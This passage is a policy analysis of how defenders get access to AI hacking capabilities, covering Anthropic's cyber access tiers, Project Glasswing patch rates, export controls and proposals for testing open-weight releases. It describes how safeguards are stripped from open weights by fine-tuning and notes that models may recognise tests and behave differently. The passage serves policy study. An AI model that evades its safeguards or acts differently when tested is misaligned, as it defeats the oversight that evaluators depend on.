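By the time OpenAI admitted responsibility, it had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved defenders. It also encouraged others to apply. Anthropic widened its programme in October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's publicly available models still "block most cyber work", but security professionals can apply for one of three levels with fewer blocks. The details below come from Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI.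 Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals; small security firms; open-source maintainers; researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident response, analysing malware, checking flaws | A few days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also authorised test attacks | A few weeks |
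| Specialized Access | Verified organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The widest range, with the fewest blocks | Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

Anthropic tested the access levels on Opus 5.5 with 50 trials of a multi-stage attack. The safeguards stopped every trial for ordinary users and 46 for Defense Access. They stopped none for Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. An approved tester therefore gets the model's full ability, while a hospital with Defense Access gets much less. That may be the right division, but the trials did not measure how often Defense Access would block a log like Hugging Face's, which matters more to a hospital that has just been attacked.

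The hospital would also need to apply in advance, because even a quick review of a few days would be slow during an intrusion. Enrolled organisations must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can watch for misuse, although in October the company expected to offer an option without retention later in the autumn. Until then, a hospital whose logs contain patient records might still prefer to run a model on its own machines.

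### Project Glasswing and who was admitted

Anthropic had run a more exclusive programme, Project Glasswing, since 7 April, and merged it into the new scheme in October. Anthropic wanted the makers of the most important software to be able to use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. It named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

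In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators and suppliers in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

This is a sensible way to share out scarce access, because a fix made by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many organisations that never use Mythos. It helps a hospital less if its main weakness is an old server or a badly configured network. Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had admitted about one in a thousand of them by June.

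*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that early access went to companies that were already large enough to be included. It argues that a defender-first window "only helps if it reaches beyond those who could already afford it". The October scheme partly addresses this by letting regional hospitals and individual researchers apply, though six months after Amazon and Apple got access.

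### How many flaws have people fixed?

Anthropic reported in October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. By the time of the report, more than 33,000 verified findings, including some from Anthropic's own open-source scans, had been rated high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. But fewer than half of the partners who answered disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

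Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely because Anthropic publishes a ledger of findings. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table adds Anthropic's May figures, a June count from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the totals EconoTimes reported on 30 November. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

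| Date (2026) | Open-source flaws counted | Fixed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 530 serious ones reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
| June | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 | 6% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| September | 2,736 in the public ledger | 202 | 7% | Garrity |
| Early November | 7,349 in the public ledger | 217 | 3% | VulnCheck |
| Late November | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 | 12% | EconoTimes |

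The rows count different things, so they do not show a steady trend. The ledger also seems to miss some fixes, since in September it listed 202 while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The low share in early November is partly due to the thousands of findings Anthropic had just added. Still, even in the late November figures, about seven in eight flaws have no confirmed fix.

Many of the delays happen before a maintainer receives a report. Anthropic had 37,966 findings by early November and had made fewer than a fifth of them public, because people usually have to check each one before reporting it. The longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first, and the ledger already listed more than 1,600 as duplicates.

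Security writer Bruce Schneier complained after the May update that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in one Firefox release with Mythos as in an earlier one with Opus 4.6, which is evidence against that claim. But the releases were different, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

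By late May, Anthropic had passed on 1,129 bugs without human checks because maintainers asked for them directly. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. By November, the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity. Curl is unusually well examined, so other projects may get more useful results.

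At the launch of its broader security programme, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The programme includes engineers who work on site with companies that protect power grids and water systems. An engineer may help these defenders more than a better model would. Anthropic also plans to cut the usual 90-day disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. A maintainer who needs two weeks per fix and works on nothing else could fix two serious flaws within the new deadline, but not ten.

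So far, Garrity has found attacks on only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The project may have found mostly unimportant flaws, or software makers may have fixed the important ones in time. The count is also weak evidence about AI-assisted attacks in general. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers used in autumn 2026, so a hospital that installs updates late is exposed even if nobody finds another flaw.

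### Will Washington reserve defender access for Americans?

The American government can decide which defenders get the strongest hosted models without a new law. After the June 2026 shutdown, the Commerce Department first restored Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations, and Anthropic's overseas partners waited longer. The government also helps review applicants for Specialized Access, which gives it another opportunity to favour domestic ones. A foreign bank that wants to test an interbank payment system would apply for this level of access.

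The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, does not appear to limit such access to US-based organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June. Zweifel-Keegan's summary in *A view from DC* covers outside audits, incident reports, $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, and studies of open-source models and cybersecurity, but mentions no nationality rule for defenders. The draft also would not let any federal agency veto a model's release.

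A US-only rule would be easier for Washington to enforce, because American officials can more easily inspect and prosecute American organisations, and having fewer users would reduce the chances of a leak. But American organisations also rely on software maintained abroad. If a European maintainer cannot use a model to check a library, a flaw the model would have found also stays in every American hospital that uses the library, unless an American finds it.

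### Third countries between two suppliers

Countries without a frontier laboratory depend on American companies for the strongest hosted models and mostly on Chinese companies for the strongest open models. CEPS illustrates Europe's dependence on American companies with the case of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which spent weeks asking Anthropic for a place in Glasswing. ENISA had only recently been admitted when the June order shut the models down, "with absolutely no European say at all".

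Other suppliers quickly took advantage. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promised access without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, Sakana advertised its new model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Such models take more than a few days to build, so the order can have influenced only their timing and marketing. Even so, Saif Khan said on a panel that he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open models as a result, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

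Chinese supply is not secure either. In early July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The draft export controls followed in October. CNAS saw a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights, and its paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights* considers what that means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without needing another government's permission.

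The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the calmer view that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply but is not doing so. The automatic licence for open-source technology supports this reading for now.

A downloaded copy of a model protects a third country from sudden decisions in Washington or Beijing. A bank in Seoul with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, for example, can keep using it as long as its own government and business partners allow it. But the copy will not improve, while attackers will move on to newer models. It therefore protects better against an interruption of a few weeks, like the one in June, than against a permanent end to open releases.

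Chatham House argues that Britain should not follow suit if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese AI. It says a ban would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories, and would do nothing about dangerous behaviour by other models. It wants Britain to concentrate on testing what models can do, whoever built them. According to the Atlantic Council, the European Commission is moving in a similar direction, with a cybersecurity plan that combines stronger testing with open models where appropriate.

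CEPS wants to control distribution more tightly by placing legal duties on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because Europe cannot easily make a Chinese developer obey the AI Act. It also wants the EU's AI Office to test models' hacking ability itself, so that officials can assess the threat without an American company's permission. The testing would help European defenders in any case, but the platform duties could hurt them if Hugging Face responded by removing strong models and a European bank could then get one only from an American provider.

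### Do defenders need comparable models?

On 24 July, two days after the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, a large group of technology companies and investors published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that because attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They accept that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that open models let many more teams find and fix flaws.

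Eight of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners signed, if Amazon's signature counts for its cloud business. These companies already had Mythos, so their own defences did not depend on open models. Many sell computing power, chips or software to people who use open models, which gives them a commercial reason to sign. They may still be right about smaller defenders, who had nothing like Mythos at the time.

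Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who doubts that openness favours defenders, replied that testing before release should settle the question. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest too. But he also argued against stopping American businesses from using open models, since criminals "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

The patching figures support Amodei's doubts. If a strong model appears as open weights, both sides can search for flaws faster. An attacker can try to use a flaw at once, but a defender has to confirm it, write a fix and persuade thousands of organisations to install it. The model speeds up these steps much less than it speeds up the search. The attacker also needs only one organisation that has not yet installed the fix. For flaws in widely used software, equal access to a model therefore tends to favour the attacker until patching gets faster.

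The signatories have a better case on detection and response. Hugging Face's staff could trace the intruder without waiting for anyone to install an update, and running a model on the company's own machines saved days. But the staff did not need a "comparable" model for this, since GLM-5.2 was good enough.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* also questions selective access, asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look for another way. A foreign intelligence service would probably just look for another way, but the restriction, like a ban on hosting, may still be worthwhile if it stops casual criminals.

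### A hospital, a maintainer and a foreign bank

The same restriction would affect the three defenders very differently. In the comparison below, the hospital is American, the maintainer works with volunteers in several countries, and the bank is outside the United States but does business there. The vague threat is against Chinese open models. The publication ban is American and covers new, powerful open weights. Like the June order, the nationality-based limit bars foreigners from the strongest hosted models.

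| | Vague threat | Publication ban | Nationality-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Probably avoids Chinese models; can apply for hosted access | Keeps existing copies; gains time to install fixes | Keeps access if the provider can check nationality |
| **Volunteer maintainer** | Little direct effect | Loses new American open models; can still get free scans | Foreign colleagues lose the hosted model |
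| **Foreign bank** | May drop Chinese models to protect its American business | Can use new Chinese models while Beijing allows them | Loses the strongest hosted models immediately |

The hospital could cope with any of these restrictions better than the other two defenders, because installing updates depends little on having the newest model. A publication ban might help it, if the delay held back attackers and the hospital used the time. A vague threat would do the most harm during an incident, when the hospital might want a private model but nobody had approved one. The hospital could also lose hosted access under a rule that was not aimed at it, as American users did in June.

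The maintainer lacks time more than access to models. A threat from Washington hardly matters to a volunteer working at home, although a contributor whose employer forbids Chinese models may have to stop using them. Under a publication ban, the maintainer could still opt into free scans from a provider. The ban might slightly reduce the number of poor bug reports that strangers produce with powerful open models, but they can also produce them with hosted models.

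Under a nationality-based limit, an American volunteer on the maintainer's project could use the hosted model but a German colleague could not, even if the German knew the vulnerable code best. The American could probably still describe a flaw to the German in an ordinary bug report, because the report gives no access to the model. But the work would be slower, because the two could not question the model, try a fix and test it again together.

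The foreign bank is the most exposed of the three. Banks respond strongly to regulators, so a regulatory threat could make it stop using Chinese models even though using them is legal. It would then rely more on American hosted models, and a nationality-based limit could suddenly end its access to those. A publication ban alone would harm the bank less, since it could still download the next Chinese release.

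The US government nearly closed both routes in 2026, when it threatened the maker of Kimi K3 about three weeks after lifting the June order. A foreign bank that fears facing both measures at once has good reason to download and test an open model now, though its American lawyers could reasonably advise against it.

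## Can an explicit rule stop short of a ban?

A government can restrict powerful open models without banning them all. It can make developers test a model before they publish its weights, release it in stages, or keep only the most dangerous models private. It can also let anyone publish weights but keep a model off the market until it passes a test. All four ideas had supporters by the summer of 2026, though most of the proposals leave out details that would decide a hard case.

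### Testing, stages, tiers and market access

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open and closed. In a statement for Anthropic, he wrote that the tests should take place before release and cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

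But the statement does not define "sufficiently capable", name a tester, or explain what would happen to a model that failed. In an essay the month before, Amodei had asked for outside testers and government power to block models that fail, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*.

The American company Thinking Machines published a plan for staged release, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a few days after Amodei's statement. A new model would go first to a limited group through an API, then to the public under monitoring, and perhaps finally be released as weights. Before publishing weights, the company can offer fine-tuning on its own servers, which gives users most of the benefits of an open model while the company can still watch for misuse. Defenders would use their early access to patch systems, and vetted researchers could study the model's internals.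 At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that it holds back this year might become safe to publish once defences improve.

Thinking Machines had recently released two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after running its own tests, giving four outside organisations early access, and training versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models provided, so the company went ahead with the release. This was an easy case, because neither model was close to the frontier. The company admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should move a model to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

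*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes sorting models into tiers by risk. Most could stay open. If a model exceeded safety thresholds but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. The restricted download is the weak point, because a single careless or dishonest researcher can make the model public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model in 2023.

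*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sets out a more detailed tiered scheme. It assigns each model to a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The thresholds are lower for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot control who uses an open model or how. The zones also depend on how well society could cope with misuse, so a model could be red one year and yellow the next.

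Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai helped write the framework, so its release is not independent evidence of whether other developers would follow the framework.

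Market access is the only one of the four ideas that Washington could apply to a Chinese company without the company's cooperation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes admitting any model, Chinese or American, that passes tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Officials could later withdraw a model if further testing revealed a flaw. China already requires developers to pass a review before offering a model to the public there, though that review is about political content.

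Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes a slower approach. The government would publish tests of Chinese models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for cloud companies and federal buyers to adopt. The Commerce Department would then use the test results to decide which models American companies may host, and for what purposes. Restrictions based on published evidence would be easier to defend to allies and in court.

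However, the standards would also cover ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A model that repeats Beijing's territorial claims poses a different kind of problem from one that helps with a cyberattack, though customers may well want to know about it. This criterion would also make a Chinese model very likely to fail, whatever its other results. The article predicts that no current Chinese model would "come close" to passing.

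The table shows how each proposal would apply to Kimi K3. The outcomes are inferences, because only the last proposal comes close to stating an outcome for this model.

| Design | Likely outcome for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Moonshot submits K3 before publishing it, but without a pass mark nobody can predict the result |
| Staged release | Defenders get K3 first and the weights come later, because K3 was better at hacking than earlier open models |
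| Tiers | Probably restricted access at first, for the same reason |
| Market access after tests | Moonshot publishes anyway, and American hosts wait for the results |
| Tests, then standards, then restrictions | K3 fails, and American companies may not host it for at least some uses |

The first three outcomes depend on Moonshot or Beijing cooperating. The last two do not, but they would leave the weights available to criminals.

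### The unpublished White House framework

On 4 August 2026, White House officials met AI companies to go over the framework President Trump ordered in June for reviewing new models. The officials do not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, which lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

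The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. But this promise does not mention the period before release, when a government can still stop weights from spreading. It also does not bind agencies acting under other laws, such as the export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting said they might extend the framework to open models.

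One reason for leaving open models out is that the framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But this does not explain leaving out an American developer of open models, such as Nvidia.

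Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still changing, according to Mitchell. The June order says that the process for testing models' hacking ability will be classified, but, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out, it does not require officials to publish the rest. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Chilson is right to separate the two, because a developer that knew the exact hacking tasks could train a model to do badly on them, but knowing the deadline or which official decides would not help anyone cheat. Agencies regularly amend published rules, so expected changes to the framework are a poor reason to hide it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed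 a public-records request for the text.

Even companies at the meeting may not have the framework's text. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they are "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). This could make disagreements over what the framework requires hard to settle.

The framework probably removes some uncertainty for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they now know roughly how long a review lasts and what it involves. Companies that were not invited know only that a standard exists. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that developers of open models are unsure whether they could submit their models for review, and that some worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others told Nolan that the exclusion could help companies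 catch up with the leaders, since they face fewer obstacles. That advantage lasts only as long as the exclusion does. The framework adds to the uncertainty for open models, because their developers must rely on an exemption that they cannot read and that officials are already considering ending.

### Would a realistic test forbid every capable open model?

Some critics think mandatory testing would amount to a ban. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, makes this charge against Anthropic's position as a whole. Mike Masnick makes a similar complaint in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), but his objection to testing is its cost. He accepts that safety testing is important but thinks a legal requirement could turn it into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He asks why Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, since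 a test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. Amodei would presumably answer that distillation helps China catch up with the United States, which is a separate worry from misuse.

The cost would be considerable for a mid-sized developer, which may not be able to hire four outside organisations as Thinking Machines did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also warns, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), that restrictions on access may favour large AI companies. However, exempting weaker models would protect most startups, and the government could pay for some of the testing. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would be enough for CAISI to evaluate models regularly.

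A harder objection is that every open model above a certain ability would fail a test with a fixed limit. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so a realistic test has to assume that somebody will and measure only what the model can do.

MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, rejects the related argument that testing is pointless because criminals will use a version of the model with its safeguards removed. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning and distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a fair case for requiring safeguards, but it does not settle whether a model should pass testing because of safeguards that its users can remove.

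Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested the worst case by training it to be as dangerous as they could. They gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and separately trained it to solve hacking puzzles. The altered models still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added a little biological capability but did not substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

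*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Inkling later went through a similar test. Both models passed, so a test that assumes safeguards will be stripped does not rule out every open release. But neither was the strongest model of its time, and each developer decided whether its own model had passed.

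#### Can developers make safeguards last?

A developer that wants to publish a stronger model could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 further weight updates on 300 million tokens of such text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

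Filtering has a serious weakness because users could supply the missing information themselves, for example with a search tool. When the researchers gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper that contained this information, the model could still answer questions about biological threats. Results also vary between attempts, and Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and poorly on niche topics or on general habits such as refusing harmful requests. For hacking, researchers do not yet know whether it can work, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

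Safeguards that developers add after training are easier to remove. Their inventors often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite work in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading "unlearning" methods, which try to erase dangerous knowledge. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

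Researchers who built TamperBench, a tool that simulates many such attacks, reached a similar conclusion. They say in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee a published model's safety.

Amodei has some hope for modular training, which confines dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release. Anthropic has worked on this with AE Studio, but Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated the approach only at small scale.

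The objection is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology. A developer may be able to pass a biological test by filtering the model's training data, though this protection is weaker when the model can use search tools. No one has shown a comparable way to remove hacking ability from a strong programming model, so a fixed limit on that ability would eventually stop developers from publishing the weights of any strong general-purpose model.

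The rule would be much less severe if the test measured a stripped model's marginal risk instead. A strong open model could then come out once others had caught up or defenders had fixed the flaws it could find. This would delay the best open models, perhaps by months, and leave most others unaffected. The delay would put Americans at a disadvantage if it applied only to them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries.

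### What a clear rule would have to state

A clear rule would let a developer work out before release whether it may publish a model. The rule would therefore have to specify a threshold, a test, a comparison, a deadline, an appeal process, a research exemption and an expiry date, each of which involves a trade-off.

The threshold determines which models developers must submit. A limit on training computation is easy to check, but a developer can stop just below it or use distillation to get a capable model with less computation. A limit on capability would catch the right models more often, but the developer cannot be sure whether a model exceeds it until someone has tested the model. The rule could use both. Developers would have to submit any model above a set amount of training computation or a set score on a public benchmark, and they could publish it only if it passed a test for dangerous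 abilities.

Some developers will be tempted to stay just under any sharp limit. A company could publish a model slightly below the limit, with instructions for fine-tuning the model past it. The rule could treat such releases as one model, but officials would then have to judge which releases belong together, which would make the rule somewhat less certain.

The test has to specify how much effort an attacker might put into modifying the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tools made by others, from groups with as much money and computing power as the developer. A test that allows for too little effort will miss dangers that appear after release, while one that allows for too much may attribute to the model abilities that an attacker would have to spend a great deal of money to add.

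The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a rule held back any model that completed a simulated network attack in more than 20% of its attempts. K3 would pass, since it succeeded in one attempt out of ten in the British and American tests. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would also pass a ten-attempt test about 38% of the time, by chance succeeding no more than twice. With 100 attempts, it would pass less than 2% of the time. AISI's highest cost estimate for a long simulated attack was $85, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. The rule would also have to limit retakes. If a developer could take the ten-attempt test three times and keep the lowest score, this model would pass about 76% of the time.

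Publishing the exact tasks would help developers prepare, but it would also help them train models to look harmless. Officials could publish the method and some sample tasks and keep the real ones secret. Tse and colleagues mention that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, and keeping the tasks secret would not solve this problem.

The comparison with existing models could use whatever is public on the day of the test. An American developer would then not have to withhold a model that is no more dangerous than a Chinese one anybody can download. But, as with DeepSeek's release policy, the limit would rise each time a less careful laboratory published something stronger. Officials could instead compare each model with a fixed list, updated once a year. The limit would then rise more slowly, but near the end of the year officials might be holding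 back models that add almost no danger beyond what is already public.

A deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely. The White House framework's 30 days is probably enough for a first round of tests, since CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. But the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, so the deadline should cover the decision as well as the testing. The rule also has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. If the developer may then publish, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through, but if the developer has to keep waiting, the agency can block a model by doing nothing.

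Amodei's statement, the Thinking Machines plan and the two Just Security articles do not set out a way to appeal. The First Amendment may require a quick appeal if courts decide that weights are speech. The developer would have to withhold the model during the appeal, because a victory for the government would mean little once the weights were public. A slow appeal could therefore cost the developer most of the model's commercial value, even if the developer won. The judge would also need to see the test results, some of which might describe how to carry out an attack, so parts of the hearing would have to be secret.

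A research exemption could let researchers download a model or only use it on the developer's servers. Downloads support more kinds of research, but one leak would defeat the restriction. The rule could therefore limit researchers to server access for the most dangerous models and allow downloads of the rest. An independent body could choose the researchers in both cases.

An expiry date would make officials justify a restriction again after a set period. A refusal to let a developer publish a model might lapse after six months if the danger is hacking, and after a few years if it is biological weapons, because new vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. Letting a restriction expire too early does more damage than letting it expire too late, since officials can lift a restriction at any time but cannot recall published weights. Officials may renew restrictions out of habit,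 so the rule could require a new test before each renewal and make them publish their reasons.
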